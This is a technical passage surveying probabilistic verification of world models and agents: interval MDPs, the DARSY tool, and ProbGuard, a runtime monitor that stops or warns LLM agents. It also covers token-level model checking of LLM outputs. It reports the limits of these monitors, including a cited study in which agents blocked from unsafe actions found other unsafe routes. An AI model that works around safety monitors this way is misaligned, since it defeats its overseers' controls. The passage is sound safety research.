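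The task policy also learns from imagined runs of the same model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. If the world model leaves out an obstacle, the task policy may learn to drive through it, and the policy will pass the check because the check relies on the same faulty prediction. A second model trained on different data would at least reduce the chance that the policy and the check share an error.

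Delgrange and colleagues' transition loss can be measured only as an average over the states that the distilled policy visits. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of this kind "conservative and often static" because they assume that the data stays the same or covers every state. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a faster shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

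Suppose the shortcut accounts for one step in a thousand in the old data, and the model's predictions there are completely wrong. This adds only 0.001 to the average loss. If the robot then learns to spend half its time in the shortcut, the average loss rises to at least 0.5, even though neither the model nor the warehouse has changed. Delgrange proposes that agents update their error estimates as they collect data and use them to limit how far ahead they plan. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiments testing this proposal.

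Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, certify the accuracy of single transitions rather than of the whole model. They use an agent's choices between goals to infer the transition probabilities it assumes. For example, an agent might have to choose between making an action succeed exactly 30 times in 100 attempts and making it succeed exactly 31 times. The count at which its preference switches reveals the success probability it assumes. If the agent's chance of reaching such goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the gap between the inferred and true probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n attempts. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

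This would be precise enough for common transitions but not for rare hazards. To measure a probability of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, a perfect agent would need goals with about 5,000 attempts. The published algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input and tests whether it lies in the inferred range, so it cannot certify a transition whose probability is unknown. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, no model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour can avoid a significant error.

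As with Le and colleagues' graphs, the training data alone cannot show how accurate the model is in unvisited states. If a simulator can start from any state, an analyst can test the model in those states by repeating an action many times from each one and comparing the results with the model's predictions. On a physical system, the same test requires taking the machine close to the hazard.

The remaining possibility is to assume that similar states behave similarly. Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions, make this assumption explicit and attach to every prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), also by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses them as the learned model for a shield. The uncertainty estimates are reliable only if the assumption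 holds. After ten metres of level floor, for example, such a model can predict with low uncertainty that the next metre is level, even if a staircase goes down from there.

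## Unknown dynamics with probability intervals estimated from samples

Lipschitz continuity is a simpler form of the assumption behind Gaussian processes. It means that the distance between two states after one step is at most a constant times their distance before it. An analyst who knows this constant and can sample the system from any state can build an abstract model with a PAC guarantee without knowing the equations of motion.

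*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this. The tool takes a simulator that can start in any state, the Lipschitz limit and a specification, such as staying safe for 15 steps. It divides the state space into small boxes (regions), samples the next state many times for each region and action, and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. It then solves the resulting interval MDP with the worst-case recursion from the first section. It outputs a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the policy meets the specification. If the specification is to stay safe for H steps, 1 minus this bound is an upper bound on the probability of a hazard within H steps.

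Peper and colleagues' intervals for camera-based systems covered only perception errors, because the equations of motion were known. DARSY's intervals cover the whole transition.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 samples from one region and action end in a hazard, which gives an estimated hazard probability of 10%. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 12.0%. If the true probability were 8.2%, 100 or more of the 1,000 samples would end in a hazard only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12.0%, 100 or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time.

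For M hazards in N samples and a permitted chance of error β′, the limits are

- lower: the β′/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters M and N − M + 1;
- upper: the 1 − β′/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters M + 1 and N − M.

The lower limit is 0 if M = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if M = N.

### Making all the intervals right at once

One of DARSY's test models has about 32 million transitions. If each had its own 95% interval, the expected number of intervals that miss the true probability could be as high as 1.6 million. A search for the best policy would also tend to select policies that look good because of these errors, as probably happened with the sepsis records.

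DARSY therefore divides the permitted chance of error among the intervals. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the errors depend on each other. For 99.9% confidence in the whole model, each of the 32 million intervals can have only about a 3 in 100 billion chance of being wrong.

The stricter confidence level widens the intervals less than one might expect, because large sampling errors are extremely rare. For 100 hazards in 1,000 samples, the interval grows from 8.2–12.0% to 4.8–17.5%, a little over three times as wide. For 10,000 hazards in 100,000 samples, the stricter interval is 9.4–10.6%.

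Transitions that never occurred in the samples are harder to handle. At this confidence, a region that none of 1,000 samples reached still has an upper limit of 2.5% on its probability. In the worst case, forty such regions could together receive nearly all the probability, and the model has 250,000 regions. DARSY avoids this by sampling in two batches. It draws a box around the next states in the first batch and treats only the regions that overlap this box as possible successors. It then estimates their intervals from the second batch. It groups everything outside the box into a single outcome with one upper limit and counts that outcome as a failure. This leaves an average of 43 possible successors for each region and action in the 32-million-transition model.

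### Different states in one region

States in the same region may behave differently, as in the aisle example. DARSY therefore works out where each sample could have ended up if it had started elsewhere in the region.

Suppose a region is 0.2 metres wide, all samples start at its centre, and the hazard begins at the 10-metre mark. Suppose also that the Lipschitz constant is 1, meaning that two states are never further apart after one step with the same noise. Any other starting point in the region is within 0.1 metres of the centre, so with the same noise it would have led to a point within 0.1 metres of the observed one.

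Of the 1,000 samples, 80 land beyond 10.1 metres and would have hit the hazard from anywhere in the region. Another 40 land between 9.9 and 10.1 metres, so whether they would have hit it depends on the starting state. DARSY computes the lower limit from the 80 certain hits and the upper limit from all 120 possible hits. With 95% confidence, the resulting interval of 6.4–14.2% contains the true hazard probability of every state in the region.

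The effect on a bounded query can be large. Suppose that every region has the same interval for its one-step hazard probability:

| What the interval allows for | One step | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| sampling error in one interval, 95% confidence | 8.2–12.0% | 58–72% |
| sampling error in 32 million intervals, 99.9% confidence | 4.8–17.5% | 39–85% |
| the same, plus different starts within a region | 3.5–20.0% | 30–89% |

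More samples reduce the sampling error but not the share of landings that are ambiguous. To reduce that share, the analyst needs smaller regions, which require more intervals and more samples.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, but it needs the Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues suggest getting it from expert knowledge or worst-case reasoning, and note that estimating it from observations requires further smoothness assumptions. If the constant is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, two cars a centimetre apart at the edge of an ice patch may end up in very different places, so a constant that is right for dry road would be far too small there.

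The noise must also be independent from one step to the next. Glare that lasts for a whole run violates this assumption, as it did in the aircraft model, unless the analyst includes the glare in the state.

### How close the guarantees come to simulation

Badings and colleagues ran DARSY on 13 tasks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples for each region and action, at 99.9% confidence. They then simulated each policy 1,000 times. The table shows some of the guaranteed success probabilities, along with the simulated success rate of the policy built from 1,000 samples:

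| Task | Step limit | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one temperature safe | yes | 2.1% | 30.2% | 54.8% | 99.3% |
| Keep four temperatures safe | yes | 61.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mountain Car | no | 5.5% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Vehicle that must dry off after water | no | 47.4% | 93.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | no | 0% | 0% | 62.2% | 10.8% |

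In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policies succeeded in every simulation at all three sample sizes. As the sample size grew, the gap between the guarantee and the simulated success rate fell from 94.5 percentage points to 23 and then to 2.6. The extra data therefore did little except tighten the guarantee.

Only the four temperature-safety tasks have a step limit. For the one with four temperatures, the upper bound on the hazard probability falls from 38.3% to 4.2% and then 0.5%. Badings and colleagues use 15 steps as an example in their instructions but do not list the horizon for each task, so these bounds can't be converted into a risk per step. The other nine tasks require the system to reach a goal safely in any number of steps, some with extra conditions on the order of events. The guarantees for these nine tasks still limit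 the probability of entering a hazard before the goal, for every horizon.

The pendulum's guarantee is 0 for both smaller sample sizes, but the policy built from 1,000 samples succeeded in 10.8% of simulations, while the one built from 10,000 succeeded in 96.7%. A policy with a guarantee of 0 can therefore perform well or badly. If the worst case is 0 for every action, the recursion cannot rank the actions, which probably explains the poor result with 1,000 samples.

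Mountain Car has the most states, about 250,000. The task with four temperatures has the most transitions, up to 436 million from only about 21,000 states, because each move can end in over a thousand regions. All the tests ran on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. With 100,000 samples, Mountain Car took about 17 minutes to model and three more to solve.

### Smaller regions do not always give better bounds

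When interval MDPs are built in a common way, the bounds may not converge to the true probability, even with more data and smaller regions. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that this can happen even when the dynamics and the noise are fully known.

Their counterexample takes a single step, in which the system reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The dynamics spread states apart, so for any given noise value, the possible next states from a region cover more space than that region and therefore always overlap at least two regions. In the simplest case, half of the noise values lead to two neighbouring regions in the goal and the other half lead to two neighbouring regions outside it.

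No single region is certain to receive any of this probability, so each has a lower limit of 0. Each could receive the whole 0.5 that arrives in its neighbourhood, so each has an upper limit of 0.5:

| Region | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal, left part | 0–50% | 0% | 50% |
| goal, right part | 0–50% | 0% | 50% |
| outside, left part | 0–50% | 50% | 0% |
| outside, right part | 0–50% | 50% | 0% |

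In the worst case the system never reaches the goal, and in the best case it always does, although the true probability is 50%. Halving the size of the regions also halves the spread of the next states, so the next states still overlap two regions and the bounds stay at 0% and 100%. If the goal were a hazard, the upper bound on the probability of reaching it would be 100% however small the regions became.

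The intervals don't preserve the fact that the two goal regions together receive exactly 50%. A set-valued MDP does, because it assigns probabilities to sets of regions. In the example, it assigns 50% to the pair of goal regions and 50% to the pair outside, without specifying how the probability is split within each pair. Both bounds are then 50%. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that these bounds converge to the best achievable probability for any fixed horizon if the system is known, its dynamics are Lipschitz, and its noise never concentrates too much probability in a small area.

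The first test compared the set-valued and interval models on a temperature controller that had to reach a target range within 20 steps without leaving a wider safe range. The gap between the set-valued model's bounds fell below 2 percentage points after eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 regions, but the interval model's gap did not narrow. In a second test, a cart had 60 steps to reach a charging station, and the interval model's bounds ran from nearly 0 to nearly 100% for a large share of the starting positions.

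The proof concerns intervals built by checking whether a set of possible next states lies inside a region or only overlaps it. DARSY builds its intervals this way, so it has the same weakness. The check does little harm if every region that a move might reach leads to success, which may be why many of DARSY's tasks still get good bounds. For some simpler systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, researchers can compute the tightest possible intervals directly, and refinement then works.

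DARSY partly addresses this problem with a two-layer interval MDP, which groups neighbouring regions into blocks and adds an interval for the probability of entering each block. A sample near the border between two regions is ambiguous for both but can still be certain for their block. On a version of the temperature task from Gracia and Lahijanian's paper without a step limit, using 100,000 samples, the guaranteed success probability rose from 0 with the ordinary model to 73.8% with the two-layer model. For the pendulum with Gaussian noise, it rose from 62.2% to 74.3%. The difference was small for most other tasks, and in a few cases the two-layer model did slightly worse because it divides the same confidence among more intervals. Samples near the border between two blocks also remain ambiguous.

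### Smaller models when the noise is independent

An ordinary interval MDP needs an interval for each combination of region, action and next region. If each of n variables has κ possible ranges, there are κⁿ regions and up to κ²ⁿ intervals for each action. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen et al., 2026) reduces this number by predicting each variable separately. For each region and action, its model stores one interval for every possible next range of every variable, for a total of n · κⁿ⁺¹ intervals per action. The model multiplies the probabilities of the separate variables to get the probability of a next region.

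This reduces the number of intervals by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n. For a robot with four variables and 30 ranges each, the factor is 6,750. Memory use fell by a factor of only 23.6, from 80 GB to 3.4 GB, because both programs leave out transitions they can treat as impossible. Across the five systems that Nazeri and colleagues tested, the factored models used 2.6 to 23.6 times less memory.

Having fewer intervals also leaves more of the permitted error for each one, but this gain is modest. The robot needs about 27% fewer samples for intervals of the same width, according to the formula that Nazeri and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality. Predicting each variable separately also leaves fewer samples ambiguous. Suppose the box of possible next states has a 50% chance of fitting inside a single range along each axis, independently of the other axes. The box then fits inside a single region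 of a four-variable model only about 6% of the time, but a factored model can still use the sample for each axis along which the box fits.

The guarantees improved in every comparison. The largest gains were for a vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle to a goal, with no step limit and 95% confidence:

| Samples per region and action | Ordinary intervals | Factored intervals |
|---|---|---|
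| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| 5,000 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |

The ordinary method ran out of memory on the four-variable robot. The factored method took more than two hours to build the model and guaranteed 86.8% with 25,000 samples.

The factored method requires the noise in different variables to be independent, and it can dangerously underestimate risk when the noise is correlated. Suppose a gust of wind hits a drone in 10% of steps, pushing it both sideways and downwards, and the drone crashes exactly when both pushes occur. The true crash probability is 10% per step, but a factored model multiplies the two 10% push probabilities and gives 1%. More samples would not correct this, because both 10% figures are accurate. The intervals do not protect against the error either, since even upper limits of 12% on each push would allow a crash probability of only 1.4%.

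### When the policy is a given neural network

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which computes how likely a system is to satisfy a requirement, from synthesis, which designs a controller to satisfy it. DARSY and the factored method mostly do synthesis. They choose one action for each region to maximise the guaranteed probability of satisfying the requirement. The guarantee applies to the resulting policy and does not cover a neural network trained for the same task, which may act differently. For tasks with a step limit, DARSY's policy also depends on the number of steps left, which most networks do not receive as an input.

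The samples can still be used to check a given policy, because Nazeri and colleagues' bounds hold, with the chosen confidence, for all policies on the abstract model at once. An analyst can compute the policy's worst-case probability with the same guarantee and no new data. But this works only if the policy picks the same action throughout each region, and an ordinary network's decision boundaries can cut through regions.

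One solution is to combine the intervals with MOSAIC's analysis of the network. The analyst finds every action that the network might pick in each region and keeps those actions as choices in the interval MDP. The model checker then computes the maximum hazard probability over both the choices and the intervals. This maximum is a sound upper bound because each action's interval holds for every state in the region, including those where the network picks that action. The bound may be much too high if there are many regions where the network might pick several actions.

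Another option is to put the network inside the simulator and treat the two as one system without actions. The model then becomes an interval Markov chain, as Samari and colleagues note for systems without a control input. The difficulty is that the Lipschitz constant must now cover the network as well. Suppose the constant is 1 for changes in the state and 0.5 for changes in the action, and the network's output can change 20 times as fast as its input. The combined constant is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. Keeping the same precision as with a constant of 1 requires regions 11 times narrower along each axis, or 14,641 times as many for a system with four variables. A network that switches between separate actions, such as "left" and "right", may have no such constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary.

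If the policy is fixed and only one start state matters, direct simulation needs far fewer samples. When all of 1,000 independent runs succeed, the success probability is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence. DARSY needed about 75 billion sampled transitions to guarantee a 97.4% success probability for Mountain Car, but it also found the policy and produced a bound for every starting region. Simulating a finite number of starts cannot give a bound for every start in a continuous range, unless an assumption such as Lipschitz continuity covers the starts in between.

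## Agents built on language models

DARSY requires a simulator that can start in any state and a limit on how far apart two nearby states can drift in one step. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. Its state includes all the text it has read and written so far, and changing one word may change its action. Runs are slow and cost money, so an analyst may have dozens of runs instead of billions of samples.

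Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro²Guard*, work with samples of this size. They build a Markov chain by counting recorded moves between abstract states, as in the navigation and sepsis models, and use it to monitor the agent as it runs. The system, renamed ProbGuard in their 2026 revision, finds the agent's current abstract state at each step and looks up the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops or warns the agent.

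### From predicates to probabilities

As in Vinzent and colleagues' method, the abstract states come from yes-or-no predicates, here based on the definition of the hazard. In one example, a household agent must never be out of the kitchen for a time T or longer while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether T has passed. Three predicates allow up to 2³ = 8 abstract states, but if the clock runs only while the stove is on and the agent is away, T cannot have passed in any other situation, which leaves five states.

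A program then counts the moves between abstract states in the recorded runs. In an example from the 2025 version, where the hazard is a microwave running with a fork inside, 31 of the 184 moves from the starting state lead to one particular next state, so this transition has a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%.

ProbGuard also applies Laplace smoothing, adding one to the count of every permitted transition. The added counts matter most in rarely visited states, where they can outnumber the recorded moves. For a state with 184 recorded moves and four permitted successors, smoothing would change a probability of 31/184 (16.85%) to 32/188 (17.02%). For a state that also has four permitted successors but only three recorded moves, none of them to the hazard, it would raise the hazard's probability from zero to 1/7 (14.3%).

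The engineer decides which transitions are permitted, which keeps smoothing from giving a positive probability to impossible ones, such as a broken object becoming whole again. However, the published algorithm also skips any recorded transition the engineer has excluded, so a transition excluded by mistake keeps probability zero even if it appears in the data.

PRISM computes the probability of never reaching the hazard from each state, with no step limit. In the microwave example, the probability of reaching the hazard is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 5%, ProbGuard would intervene at that point, before the agent turns the microwave on. Since each state has only one such probability, a program can compute them all in advance. This reduces the delay per decision from 430 milliseconds to less than 30 for household models with up to 16 states.

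### Deadlines as countdowns

Some rules set a deadline for a response, such as moving off within K steps after a light turns green. The abstract state does not record how much time is left, so ProbGuard adds a counter to the model. The counter starts at K when the light turns green and goes down by one each step. It switches off if the car moves in time, and the model enters a violation state if the counter runs out first. PRISM then checks a model whose states are pairs of an abstract state and a counter value. With 8 abstract states and K = 10, there are at most 96 pairs, because the counter has 12 possible values (1 to 10, off, and violation).

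The 2025 version instead used a predicate to record whether the car had broken the rule in the last 100 time frames. Unlike a countdown, this predicate doesn't show that a violation is approaching, because it changes only after one occurs.

A deadline of K steps applies to each response separately, with the counter restarting at every green light, whereas a horizon of H steps limits how many steps the whole query covers. Suppose the car moves off with probability 0.7 at each step and K = 3. It misses a single deadline with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, and it misses at least one of 20 deadlines with probability 42%. A query with H = 3 from the first green light would give only 2.7%. ProbGuard's main query has no step limit, so it covers every light until the run ends. An analyst could also combine a deadline and a horizon by computing the probability of missing any deadline within H steps.

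The countdown does not correct the learned probabilities. Suppose T is 10 steps in the stove example, and the log contains 100 trips out of the kitchen with the stove on. Ninety trips last 5 steps, and ten last more than 10 steps. An agent still away at its sixth step is then certain to break the rule. With the predicates alone, all ten steps belong to one abstract state, so the model gives a 10% chance of the hazard on this trip no matter how long the agent has been away.

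A countdown improves this estimate. The log contains 90 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 550 steps away from the kitchen and 90 returns, so the chance of returning is 16.4% per step. At the sixth step, the chance of staying away for the remaining five steps is 0.836⁵, or 41%. With θ = 0.7, ProbGuard would now intervene, whereas with the predicates alone it would not. To get the correct 100%, the learner would need a separate row of probabilities for each counter value.

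### What the monitor did for a household agent

The main test used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini in SafeAgentBench, a simulator for household tasks. For each task, Wang and Sun learned a model from 30 runs. They tried two interventions. "Stop" ends the run, and "reflect" adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it continue.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
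| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completions. The strictest stop setting reduced unsafe runs by 93.60% but kept only 17.5% of completions.

A monitor that stopped runs at random would remove equal shares of unsafe runs and completions. ProbGuard does only slightly better in its mildest setting, where 72% of unsafe runs and 82% of completions remain. It does much better with warnings, where 35% of unsafe runs and 80% of completions remain.

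A run can also complete its task and still be unsafe. In the microwave example, the instruction was to heat the fork, so completing the task meant causing the hazard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, recommends counting only tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. The table does not include this share, but its figures give bounds on it. Without a monitor, at least 59.38 − 40.63 = 18.75% of runs were complete and safe. With the strictest stop setting, at most 10.42% were, so this setting reduced the share of tasks completed safely. With warnings, the share was between 33.67% and 47.74%, which may be higher or lower than without a monitor.

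The 2025 version also tested AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules at each step without predicting anything. It reduced unsafe runs to 19.79% and left the completion rate at 59.38%. An engineer who can write good rules may therefore not need a learned model, although such rules often apply only when a violation is imminent.

Dantas and colleagues include the 65.37% result in their review and note that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. They give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty of evidence, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

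### How warnings change the agent

If ProbGuard's probabilities were exact, stopping would keep the share of unsafe runs to at most 1 − θ. A run whose initial risk is above 1 − θ would stop immediately, and stopping any other run early can only prevent hazards. The observed share at θ = 0.9 is 2.60%, well within the limit of 10%. The argument works because the query has no step limit. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield checks only a few steps ahead, so a run can pass every check and still be likely to end in a hazard.

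The argument does not apply to warnings, because a warning adds text to the agent's prompt and the model's counts come from runs without such text. At θ = 0.9, 14.07% of the runs with warnings were unsafe, which is above 10%. An analyst could recount from new runs with warnings switched on, but changing θ or the wording of the warnings would change the agent's behaviour again, and the new counts would no longer apply.

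Blocking actions has a similar problem. Dantas and colleagues review a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by transaction-handling agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

### Early warnings and false alarms on the road

The second test used Apollo 9.0, a self-driving system not built on a language model. The hazards were collisions and traffic violations. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard's earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation, and it raised no false alarms on safe drives in six kinds of scenario. If there was only one safe drive of each kind, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

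Stricter thresholds extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. The 2025 version reported that ProbGuard predicted the violations in all seven of its scenarios when it intervened at a risk above 0.3. That setting corresponds to θ = 0.7 in the revised version, where every safe drive triggers an alarm, so the seven predictions do not show that ProbGuard can distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

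The missing step limit also makes the driving probabilities hard to interpret. In a difficult left turn, the model estimates a 47% chance of a collision for a nearly stationary car and 57% for a moving car with a priority vehicle ahead. These figures cover the whole remaining drive, so they do not show whether a collision is likely within two seconds or two minutes. Neither state would trigger an alarm at θ = 0.3, which requires a risk above 70%.

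### Thirty runs and the certified sample size

A warning can be useful even if its probability is wrong, as long as dangerous states usually get lower safety values than harmless ones. A PAC guarantee, which limits the error of the probability itself, needs far more data. Wang and Sun calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs under a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs for each household task and each driving scenario. Even if the probability of a hazard is estimated directly from the share of runs that end in one, Hoeffding's inequality with 30 runs guarantees only that the error is at most 25 percentage points.

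The household figures are so high because small errors in the transition probabilities can have large effects on a query without a step limit. Suppose a car stays in the same abstract state for a long time, with a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of a collision and the same chance of reaching its destination. The probability that it eventually collides is 50%. If the chance of a collision in the model is instead 2 in 100,000 per step, the computed probability is 67%. The error in this probability is about 17,000 times the error in the transition probability.

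Wang and Sun compute an upper limit on this amplification for each learned model. The limit is between 1 and 481 for the household models and between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for the driving models with smoothing. In the driving models, the car has a probability above 99.9% of staying in its abstract state at each step, and moves to other states have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. The required number of recorded moves grows at least with the square of the amplification factor. For a factor of 10⁷, the guarantee would need several quadrillion recorded moves from every state.

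A step limit would avoid most of this amplification. As shown in the aisle section, with a limit of H steps, an error of e in every row changes the hazard probability by at most H · e. With H = 1,000, the error is amplified by a factor of at most 1,000, however long the car stays in one state. A bounded query would also suit a warning better, since a driver needs to know about the next few seconds.

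Smoothing is especially harmful in such slow models. Suppose a car spends 100,000 recorded steps in one state and then leaves it safely, and the only other permitted exit is a collision. Adding one to each count gives two safe exits and one collision, so the model's probability of eventually colliding is 33%, although no collision was recorded. Over a horizon of 100 steps, it is 0.1%.

For driving, Wang and Sun therefore use unsmoothed counts, which is why 185 to 1,016 runs are enough for the weaker guarantee. Any transition that never occurred in those runs then has a probability of zero. The theorem behind these sample sizes also covers only the probability of failure from the start of a run, which, by the balancing argument, is the fraction of recorded runs that fail. A monitor needs the probability of failure from the car's current state, and the same model can be wrong there.

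The 2025 version used a rule that left out the amplification factor. In its example, with ten states, an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the rule requires about 1,087 recorded moves from a state, so 400 are too few. Recording that many moves limits the error in the state's transition probabilities but not the error in the hazard probability.

Even the full guarantee assumes that the predicates capture everything that affects the next move. Wang and Sun state that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of predicates.

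### Instructions as a start distribution

The agent's instruction and surroundings determine how a run begins. By default, ProbGuard draws them uniformly from the available options. Suppose there are ten instructions, and one of them leads to the hazard in half its runs while the others never do. Uniform sampling then gives an average hazard probability of 5%. If users give the dangerous instruction in 40% of their requests, the probability in actual use is 20%.

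Reweighting the starting states would not be enough to correct this, because the instruction is not one of the predicates. When a fork is in the microwave, an agent told to heat the fork will probably switch the microwave on, while one told to clean the microwave will take the fork out. A model that covers both tasks averages the two behaviours, as the aisle model did with two positions. Learning a separate model for each task, as Wang and Sun did in the household test, avoids this problem, but a user's new instruction has no model until someone has recorded runs for it.

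The predicates also leave out most of the agent's memory. An agent that has just failed to open a cupboard three times may act differently from one that has not tried, even if every predicate has the same value for both. Wang and Sun consider this dependence on the past a primary threat to the validity of their results. An engineer can add predicates for important past events, but each new predicate can double the number of states, leaving fewer recorded moves for each state.

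### Checking generated text token by token

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an analyst can also build a Markov chain without counting observed transitions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, do this with a tool called LLMChecker. The prompt is the only starting state, and each later state is the complete text so far, so the chain keeps the full history and never merges different texts. The horizon is L tokens, after which the tree of possible texts ends.

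A complete tree would be far too large, since a model chooses from thousands of tokens at every step. LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a limit α or their number reaches a limit k, and sends the remaining probability to an end state. A scoring program labels each text, for example by counting words associated with men and women. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

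The cut can remove most of the probability. If each step keeps only the fraction α, the share left after L tokens is αᴸ, so up to 1 − αᴸ ends up in the end state. If the limit k stops the selection before it reaches α, the loss can be even larger. For some of the published checks, this gives:

| Model and property | α | Tokens | Result | Cut before k applies, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, text leans male | 0.8 | 5 | 3.65% | 67% |
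| Mistral-7B, text leans female | 0.8 | 5 | 0.30% | 67% |
| Gemma-7B, close copy of a novel's opening | 0.9 | 5 | 33% | 41% |
| Gemma-2B, close copy of the same opening | 0.9 | 5 | 6% | 41% |
| Gemma-7B, positive text about an exam | 0.9 | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma-2B, story stays readable | 0.6 | 10 | 1.58% | 99.4% |

Cut texts do not count as reaching the label, so the results in the first five rows are lower limits on the true probabilities. They can prove that an unwanted text is likely, but not that it is unlikely. Gemma-7B, for example, produces the close copy with a probability of at least about 33%, whatever the cut tokens would have led to. But the probability that Mistral's text leans male could be anywhere from 3.65% to 71%, even if k never took effect. Labelling the end state as a hazard and repeating the query would give the matching upper limit.

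In practice, the cut tokens may matter less than this worst case allows. Gross and colleagues repeated one check of Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000. The result rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, while the number of states grew from 499 to 9,637. But this check covered only two tokens, and each further token adds to the loss.

Checking longer texts quickly becomes impractical, and an agent may write hundreds of tokens before a single action. For Mistral-7B, five tokens produced about 255,000 states, and building and checking the resulting model took over 13 hours. That is roughly 12 continuations per token. At that rate, ten tokens would produce about 60 billion states.

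The results also apply only to one exact prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in "The player won because" with similar words, "athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock". A safety claim about users' prompts would need a start distribution over prompts and a separate tree for each prompt.

### Language models that choose actions in a written MDP

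If an engineer has written an MDP of the environment, a language model can take the place of the policy network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to support this. The tool builds the chain as before, but it describes each state in a prompt and reads the action from the language model's answer. The transition probabilities are exact because they come from the written MDP.

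The tests used five small open models and three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent on a frozen lake must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The hazard probabilities, without a step limit, were:

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
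| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| conventionally trained network | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's policy cannot reach the goal on the frozen lake, so its 0% is not a success, even though it looks like the best result. The lake has 16 positions, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven, but the policy can reach only four. The published counts of states and transitions fit an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. A second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have revealed the failure.

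The taxi results would depend on the step limit H. Each of the failing policies produces a chain of 11 states with one transition each, so the taxi follows a single path. If the fuel runs out in the last state, this happens at step 10, and the hazard probability would be 0% for H = 9 and 100% for H = 10.

Each result applies to a particular combination of a language model, a prompt and a program that reads the model's answers. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers, and the program has to replace such answers with a default action or treat them as errors. The taxi prompt mentions only the position, the fuel level and the petrol station, so a safe policy may never pick up a passenger. The models have only a few billion parameters, and the results do not show how models with many more parameters would perform.

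The prompt contains only the current state, so the method does not cover an agent that remembers earlier steps. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seed so that the language model would give the same answer each time. If a model without a fixed seed would choose a fatal action in 10% of its answers to a given prompt, fixing the seed changes this to either 0% or 100%. Gross and Spieker's weighted sum for stochastic policies would give the correct 10%, but it needs the probability of each action, which Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide. For a short answer such as "up", LLMChecker's method could calculate the action's probability from the probabilities of one or two tokens. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, the probability of an action is a sum over all the reasoning texts that could lead to it, so an analyst would have to estimate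 it by sampling.
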